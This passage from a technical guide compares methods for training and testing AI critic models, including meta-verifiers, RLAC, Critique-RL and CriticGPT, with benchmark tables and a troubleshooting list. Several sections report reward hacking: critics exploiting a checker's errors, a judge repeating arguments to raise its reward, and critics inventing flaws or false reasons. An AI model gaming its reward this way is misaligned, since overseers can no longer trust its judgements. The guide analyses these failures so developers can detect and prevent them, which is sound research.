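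With the meta-verifier in the reward, the average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores they gave to proofs stayed equally accurate. The meta-verifier also supplied these grades, so some of the rise may reflect analyses that score higher with the meta-verifier without being sounder. The paper doesn't report expert grades for the same comparison.

With the second verifier, Shao and colleagues could also label new proofs without people. A single analysis can miss a subtle flaw, so they have the verifier analyse each proof many times. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of finding a certain flaw, at least one of 64 analyses will find it 99.9% of the time. But the verifier can also invent flaws. If it does so in 5% of its analyses of a correct proof, 64 analyses will produce at least one invented flaw 96% of the time. More analyses therefore help only if something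 filters out the invented flaws.

The meta-verifier assesses each critical analysis several times, and a majority vote decides whether the analysis passes. The proof gets the lowest score that any analysis gave it if enough of the analyses with that score pass. If no reported issue survives, the proof gets 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. This procedure completely replaced human labeling in the last two rounds of training, and they report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

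The model that writes the proofs is trained on the same idea. It also assesses its own proof, which determines 24% of its reward. If the proof is worthless, the model receives a reward of 0.24 for describing the flaws accurately and nothing for claiming that the proof is correct.

### Testing one named failure

Some claims are specific enough for an outside tool to test. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the critic identifies one likely failure in an answer and a validator tests it. For a biography, the critic selects a claim it predicts is false and gives its sentence number. For a program, it writes a test input. If the failure is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

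One test can stand in for many because an answer is fully correct only if it passes every possible check. With *R*(*c*) = 1 if the answer passes check *c* and 0 if it fails, full correctness is

min over all *c* of *R*(*c*)

Unlike an ideal critic, a real critic sometimes misses a check that the answer would fail, and the policy is then rewarded for a faulty answer.

The validator for biographies first checks that the claim appears in the sentence. Without this step, the critic could win by attributing a false claim to a biography that doesn't contain it. The validator then checks the claim against Wikipedia. For programs, it runs the critic's input through both the policy's program and a reference program and compares the outputs. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the reference programs. They passed the dataset's tests, but some may be wrong.

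In one example, a program was supposed to resize a drawing and fill only the new area with empty pixels, but it erased the whole drawing. Before training, the critic suggested testing it by resizing an empty canvas, which the program handles correctly. After training, it suggested enlarging a 2 × 2 canvas with every pixel filled, which exposes the bug.

On eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B, RLAC raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact during training reached 86.7% and needed 438,949 checks, compared with 76,800 for RLAC. On programming benchmarks, RLAC raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct from 55.1% to 56.6%. Training on the dataset's own tests raised it to 55.9% and used about eleven times as many problems.

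Wu and colleagues also replaced the validator's results with random ones. The share of correct facts in biographies written by the smaller Qwen3-4B then fell slightly from its starting point of 61.9% to 60.7%, so the gains depend on a reliable validator.

When the critic was frozen, the share of its programming tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the policy adapted, while a critic that kept learning stayed above 39%. The policies' final HumanEval scores differed by only two problems out of 164. On biographies, the policy trained with the frozen critic got a slightly higher share of facts right (82.5% compared with 81.7%), but it did so by writing less, averaging 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6.

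RLAC ensures that the named failure is real, but it doesn't check the critic's reason. If the critic correctly flags a birthplace as wrong and then gives another wrong birthplace, it still earns the reward. The critic also has to name a failure in every answer, so the validator has to decide whether a correct answer passes.

### Checking the checker

Each of these checkers can be wrong too, but Shao and colleagues argue that reviewing a reported issue is easier than finding one, and that models learn to do it from fewer examples. In the proof about *n*³ − *n*, for example, refuting the objection about 0 takes one multiplication, while finding the gap means working out what divisibility by 6 requires. Their claim is an observation from their labeling work, and they give no figures comparing the two tasks, though the agreement between their automatic labels and experts supports it.

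An experiment by Wang and colleagues seems to point the other way. They asked three models whether each of their 49 hand-labeled critiques was sound, first without a human critique and then by comparing core arguments with one:

| Checking model | Agreement without a human critique | Agreement with a human critique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

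These models were only prompted, whereas Shao and colleagues trained their meta-verifier on expert grades, and newer models would probably do better. The task also differed, because some flawed critiques of chat answers contain nothing false but focus on a trivial point and omit the decisive weakness. To detect the omission, the checker has to find that weakness on its own. I therefore think the argument that checking is easier is convincing for invented flaws but not for missed ones. The meta-verifier can't help with a flaw that no analysis reports, and repeated analyses won't reveal it if the first verifier never detects that kind of error.

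The critic can learn to exploit the checker's mistakes, just as a model can learn to exploit those of a reward model. Suppose 15% of critiques contain an invented flaw, and the checker accepts 10% of these and 90% of the sound ones. At first, only about 2% of the accepted critiques contain an invented flaw, but that share can grow while the reward keeps rising.

Wang and colleagues saw their judge exploit its reward. When they rewarded only recall, it listed as many arguments as it could. When they rewarded F1 instead, it eventually began repeating the same argument, and the reward for its critiques rose while its choices got worse. They had to add an instruction to check for repetition. Li and colleagues acknowledge that keeping their checker fixed doesn't rule out such exploitation.

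Updating the checker helps keep it accurate as the judge's critiques change. Wang and colleagues found that a frozen copy of MetaRM became less accurate, while a copy they kept training on new comparisons with human critiques did not. The updates reused existing human critiques, so keeping a checker current doesn't necessarily require new human work in every round.

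## Choosing a training method and testing the critic

The choice of training method depends mainly on whether a program can check answers. If it can't, people or a stronger model must write example critiques for SFT or compare critiques for a reward model. If it can, the critic can also learn from whether its verdicts are correct and from the revisions that follow its advice.

| | SFT | Reward model and PPO | Reward for correct verdicts | Reward for correct revisions |
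| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Example critiques, usually thousands | Comparisons of critiques, usually by people | Answers labeled right or wrong | Questions with tests or reference answers, and a policy that revises |
| Checkable answers | Optional, but useful for filtering | Optional | Required, unless people label the answers | Required, unless a judge model compares the revisions |
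| Compute | Lowest | High: the critic, reward model and value network all need training | High: several critiques of each answer | Highest: at least one revision for every critique as well |
| Stability | Good | Sensitive to the value network and the penalty for drift | Good if the data has equal numbers of right and wrong answers | Noisy, because luck affects every revision |
| Typical failure | Learns the style of a critique and rejects too many right answers | Exploits the reward model's mistakes | Gives invented reasons for correct verdicts | Approves almost everything, or recommends large rewrites |

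A developer can use several of these methods in turn. When answers can be checked, a sensible order is SFT on a few thousand filtered critiques, then a reward for verdicts, then a reward for verdicts and revisions together. Small critics don't need a large cluster for this, as Xi and colleagues ran all their Critique-RL experiments on eight GPUs.

### Five methods on the same problems

Those experiments include the most direct comparison of training methods. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned every critic on 6,000 example critiques, 2,000 for each of three datasets. STaR added rounds of sampling and filtering. Retroformer used PPO and CTRL used GRPO, both with rewards based on the policy's revisions. The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct after revision when the policy and critic were the same size. The last two columns are averages over the six cases.

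| Critic | 3B, MATH | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, AQuA | 7B, MATH | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, AQuA | Average | Verdict accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.90 | 66.03 | 50.00 | 45.74 | 75.66 | 63.39 | 56.3 | – |
| SFT | 44.24 | 69.14 | 46.46 | 51.84 | 78.77 | 59.45 | 58.3 | 70.1 |
| STaR | 44.38 | 71.95 | 50.39 | 54.06 | 80.52 | 57.87 | 59.9 | 71.8 |
| Retroformer | 44.54 | 70.51 | 51.18 | 52.34 | 80.82 | 63.39 | 60.5 | 69.5 |
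| CTRL | 46.14 | 70.58 | 53.54 | 53.86 | 81.35 | 64.96 | 61.7 | 72.5 |
| Critique-RL | 48.60 | 75.89 | 56.69 | 58.40 | 87.72 | 65.75 | 65.5 | 82.3 |

Retroformer and CTRL beat plain SFT in all six cases, but their advantage over STaR is much less clear. STaR slightly beat both on MATH with the 7-billion-parameter model and on GSM8K with the smaller one. Without AQuA, the averages are 62.7% for STaR, 62.1% for Retroformer and 63.0% for CTRL. AQuA is multiple-choice, so a poor critique can lead to the right option by luck and pass STaR's filter, which may be why STaR did worse there. On problems without answer options, STaR's sampling and filtering did about as well as the older reinforcement learning methods, and it is simpler to set up.

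Critique-RL has the best score in every column. It is also the only method of the five with a direct reward for verdicts, and its verdict accuracy is about 10 points higher than the next best.

However, Xi and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, on small models and only on mathematics, though CTRL was designed for code and Retroformer for agents. Critique-RL also trained in two stages of 500 steps each. With only the second stage, the smaller critic's lead over CTRL shrinks from 2.5 points to 1.5 on MATH and from 3.2 to 0.4 on AQuA. Critique-RL's lead was also small on a different model family. With Llama3.2-3B on GSM8K, Critique-RL reached 52.99%, CTRL 52.24% and SFT 50.80%. None of the critics were trained on human comparisons, so the experiment doesn't test CriticGPT's method.

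A developer could also train the policy instead of using a critic. Xi and colleagues tried this with the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH. The policy reached 49.78% accuracy with reinforcement learning on answers alone, and 56.52% with SCoRe, which trains a model to correct itself. A policy that had only supervised training reached 58.40% when paired with the Critique-RL critic.

Producing an answer, a critique and a revision takes three generations, so the policy without a critic should get extra attempts for a fair comparison. A majority vote over three answers from the policy trained on answers reached 52.39%, and a vote over twelve reached 56.75%. But this policy had gained only 4 points from its training, while the same base model gained an average of 15 points from training on answers in the second-order rollout experiments, though on different tests. A better-trained policy might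 have benefited less from a critic.

### New problems and new policies

A critic's test data should consist of natural errors on questions that aren't in its training data. Some tests should also use other kinds of tasks and other policies.

Xi and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter critics on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and on TheoremQA. On SVAMP, accuracy rose from 80.3% without a critic to 85.1% with CTRL and 89.7% with Critique-RL. SVAMP is a fairly easy test of transfer because its problems resemble those in GSM8K. On the less familiar TheoremQA, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 21.1% with CTRL and 21.4% with Critique-RL. The two critics differ on TheoremQA by only two or three questions out of 800.

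Another useful comparison is with two trivial critics, one that approves every answer and one that rejects every answer. Xi and colleagues trained a critic on 30,000 questions from several subjects and tested it with a policy that solved few competition problems:

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy's first answers correct | 11.98% | 6.67% |
| Correct after revision with the SFT critic | 12.30% | 7.50% |
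| Correct after revision with Critique-RL | 13.75% | 8.50% |
| SFT critic's verdict accuracy | 22.71% | 6.67% |
| Critique-RL's verdict accuracy | 53.44% | 30.10% |
| Verdict accuracy of rejecting everything | 88.02% | 93.33% |

On AIME 2025, the SFT critic's verdict accuracy equals the policy's own accuracy, so the critic probably approved every answer. Critique-RL raised verdict accuracy from 6.67% to 30.10%, but its critic still approved most of the wrong answers. A developer who looked only at the increase could miss this.

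### Supplying the correct verdict

When revision fails to help, the cause may be bad verdicts, bad advice or both. One way to find out is to let a program with the correct answers choose which answers to revise, so that any gain in accuracy comes from repairs. If *a* is the accuracy before revision and *b* the accuracy after it, the share of wrong answers that the policy repairs is

(*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

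The table applies this to Xi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter critics. "Own" means revision depended on the critic's own verdicts, and "supplied" means the program chose the answers.

| Critic | MATH, own | MATH, supplied | MATH, wrong answers repaired | AQuA, own | AQuA, supplied | AQuA, wrong answers repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 51.8 | 55.7 | 18% | 59.4 | 68.5 | 14% |
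| STaR | 54.1 | 56.3 | 19% | 57.9 | 70.1 | 18% |
| Retroformer | 52.3 | 55.6 | 18% | 63.4 | 72.0 | 24% |
| CTRL | 53.9 | 57.6 | 22% | 65.0 | 73.6 | 28% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 | 63.1 | 32% | 65.7 | 78.3 | 41% |

On AQuA, the policy scored 63.4% without a critic. With the SFT and STaR critics, the score fell below this when the critics gave their own verdicts and rose above it when the program supplied the verdicts. The problem was therefore the critics' verdicts, which more training on advice alone would not have addressed.

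On both datasets, the Critique-RL critic gained more from supplied verdicts than the SFT critic did, even though its own verdicts were much better. When a critic gives better advice, each wrong answer it mistakenly approves is one that had a better chance of being corrected.

These repair rates reflect both the critic's advice and the choice of which answers to revise, which already contains information. AQuA's questions have five options, so replacing each wrong answer with one of the other four at random would repair 25% of the errors, more than the policy repaired with three of the five critics. A good control is to tell the policy only that its answer is wrong and measure how many errors it repairs.

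Conversely, critics can find bugs that a classifier misses. McAleese and colleagues looked at the 10% of cases where their largest classifier for planted bugs was most confidently wrong. Critics still found the bug in about 54% of them. A classifier missing a bug is therefore poor evidence that a similar model can't describe it.

### Checking for invented flaws

A program can do part of this check. A critique that rejects a correct answer almost always contains an invented flaw, so the rejection rate on correct answers is a useful first measure. For incorrect answers, someone has to read the critique and decide whether the reported flaw is real.

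When McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, they had raters score invented problems separately from missed ones. They hid the source of each critique and let nobody rate their own. Raters also explained their scores in writing, and more experienced reviewers rechecked some of their tasks, a median of 14% per rater.

It can still be hard to confirm that a flaw is invented. In one published sample, CriticGPT reviewed a person's encryption code. It warned that the code's library could clash with an outdated one of the same name, and that the code skipped a check for tampered messages. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is invented, but they don't say which. Most readers would have to look up the library to find out.

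Sample size matters too. If reviewers read 100 critiques and find no invented flaws, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. How the sample is chosen matters at least as much. Xi and colleagues had GPT-4o assess 600 Critique-RL critiques with access to reference solutions, and it rated 93.3% of them high-quality. But all 600 had led to a successful repair, so the figure doesn't cover the critiques most likely to be bad. Even among these, GPT-4o found that 3.8% misjudged the answer, so the policy sometimes repaired its work despite the critique.

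### RealCritic, ProcessBench and JudgeBench

Public benchmarks let developers compare critics on the same answers, but they measure different abilities. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, measure critiques by the corrections they lead to. They first had people rate critiques from CriticBench, an earlier benchmark that judges a critique by its verdict:

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
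| --- | --- | --- |
| High-quality critique | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| Low-quality critique | 26.0% | 4.1% |

About a third of the critiques with a right verdict were low-quality. Critiques with a wrong verdict were high-quality more often (78%) than those with a right one (68%). This difference could be due to chance, because the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 123 critiques, 23 of them with a wrong verdict. Even so, the verdict was a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the critique.

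RealCritic has 2,093 solutions to mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, and about half of the solutions are wrong. When several models failed a question, Tang and colleagues took the wrong solution from the strongest of them, because its mistakes tend to come with more detailed reasoning. They took correct solutions from the weakest model that succeeded, because its solutions often contain unclear or faulty steps.

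The same model writes the critique and the correction, so a model could ignore the solution and solve the problem afresh. Tang and colleagues adjusted the prompt and added a check to discourage this. Their results from January 2025 cover models that are now well out of date, but they show how to read the benchmark:

| Model | Solving directly | After critiquing its own solution | After critiquing another model's solution |
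| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

About 50% of the other models' solutions were correct, so every model improved on that accuracy. But four of the six models got fewer answers right after reading a solution than when they solved the problems directly, apparently because wrong solutions misled them.

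Only o1-mini, a reasoning model, improved its own solutions by critiquing them. Some of that gain may come from fixing the format of its answers. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it scored 68.1% when it answered directly, while the other five models scored 87% to 94%. After self-critique, it scored 87.5%.

ProcessBench, which Chen and colleagues used for SPC, tests whether a critic can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognise that there is none. It does not score how useful the critic's advice is.

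JudgeBench tests only discrimination, by having a critic choose between two answers from GPT-4o on subjects that include general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Xie and colleagues had their CTRL critic write several critiques of each answer and picked the answer it called correct more often. The critic chose correctly 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although its critique training had covered only programming.

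A developer who wants a critic to guide revisions could use ProcessBench to check that it finds errors, but should choose between critics by the quality of the revisions they lead to. The developer should also check whether the training data overlaps with any of these benchmarks, since their questions come largely from public datasets.

### Hard programs and small critics

McAleese and colleagues also tested whether critiques help people judge code when the right answer is known. They gave contractors two solutions to a competition problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed and couldn't run the code. An early version of CriticGPT, without the search that later made its critiques longer, wrote one critique of each solution. The critiques did not significantly change the contractors' accuracy.

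McAleese and colleagues suspect that the comparison put the critic at a disadvantage. To find problems hard enough for people, they had to sample many solutions from ChatGPT, while the critic had only one attempt at each. They didn't test whether more compute would have helped the critic. They expected the test to become more useful as critics improved, because people's accuracy fell steeply on harder problems, which left room for a critic to help.

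This experiment also shows why counting bugs isn't enough to test a critic. The finished CriticGPT found many bugs in ordinary code, but that doesn't mean it would have helped people choose correctly between two difficult programs. If a critic is meant to help people decide, the test should measure how often they decide correctly with and without it.

In their experiment with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, Xie and colleagues varied the size of the policy as well as the critic. The table shows how much revision changed the number of CodeContests problems solved, relative to the first attempt:

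| Policy | 7B critic | 14B critic | 32B critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | −33% | +22% | −11% |
| 14B | −9% | −9% | +9% |
| 32B | 0% | +30% | +50% |

In three cases, the critic was smaller than the policy. It lowered the score in one, had no effect in another and raised it by 30% in the third. Xie and colleagues conclude that critics less capable than the policy typically make results worse, but these three cases don't fully support that claim, and each percentage depends on only a handful of programs. Still, a small, untrained critic was unreliable even when it had the test results, and the researchers chose the 32-billion-parameter model for CTRL.

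Training can make a small critic useful to a larger policy. DeepCritic, for example, produced a 5-point gain on MATH with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the policy. Xi and colleagues ran a similar test with the same policy, but Critique-RL's 7-billion-parameter critic raised its accuracy by only 1.2 points, from 79.1% to 80.3%, and critics trained with SFT, Retroformer or CTRL added 0.3 points or less. A developer should therefore test a small critic with the policy it will assist, because gains with a policy of the critic's own size may not carry over.

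### Judgement without checkable answers

Testing is harder when no program can decide which answer is right. Xi and colleagues trained a critic for news summaries and used a reward model to score each summary before and after revision. The trained critic raised the score by 1.12 points, compared with 0.25 for the same model before training. However, the same reward model had also supplied the training reward, so the test couldn't show whether the critic had learned to exploit it. A separate judge, preferably human, would make the result more convincing.

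Experts can supply the answer key if they agree well enough. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher was confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time.

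The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on about 55 of the 92 pairs (60%). Guessing would do at least this well about 4% of the time, and Fable 5 was the best of many models, so even its result could be partly luck. It agreed on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models otherwise give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its prompt.

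Baig and colleagues prompted these general models without training them as critics, so the result is a baseline for judging research and doesn't measure what critic training could achieve. The models may also have had too little opportunity to reason. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about 10 minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web.

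When a decision eventually has a measurable result, that result can serve as a label. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) uses recorded attempts at long tasks where an agent chose between two directions. The outcome later in the record determines which direction is labelled better, and the model has to choose without seeing that outcome. A model trained to make these judgements also advised another agent on unseen tasks, raising its success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%. This approach could work for research proposals too, but someone would have to carry out both proposals in each pair, which is slow and expensive.

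### Symptoms and remedies

Many failures in these tests have recognisable signs. This table lists the most likely causes, which a developer should confirm before retraining.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The critic rejects nearly every answer | Most of the training answers were wrong | Use equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and measure accuracy on each separately |
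| The critic approves nearly every answer | A reward for revisions alone favored caution | Train on verdicts first, and keep the verdict reward when adding the revision reward |
| Verdicts improve but revisions don't | The advice is vague, or the policy ignores it | Supply the correct verdict to test the advice, then reward revisions or train the policy to use critiques |
| Revisions repair many answers but break others | The critic's verdicts are poor | Add a verdict reward, or revise only when several critiques reject the answer |
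| Verdicts are right but the reasons are false | The reward depends only on the verdict | Require the location of the first error, or check the reported flaws with a second verifier |
| The critic finds planted errors but misses natural ones | The planted errors are too easy or of the wrong types | Add the policy's own wrong answers to the training data |
| The critic helps less as the policy improves | The training errors are out of date | Sample new answers from the current policy and continue training |
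| The reward rises but people's ratings fall | The critic exploits the reward model or checker | Collect new ratings, update the reward model and strengthen the penalty for drift |
| The reward hardly changes during training | The critiques in each group nearly all succeed or all fail | Choose answers of medium difficulty, or do more SFT first |
| A generic critique helps as much as the critic's own | The gain comes from the second attempt | Compare critiques of the same answer, and keep only those that beat revision without a critique |
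| The policy succeeds by copying from the critique | The critique gives away the solution | Filter out critiques that state the answer, and reward advice that leaves the repair to the policy |
| Benchmark scores are high but the critic is little use in practice | The benchmark measures only verdicts, or its questions were in the training data | Split the data by question, and test revisions with the policy that the critic will serve |
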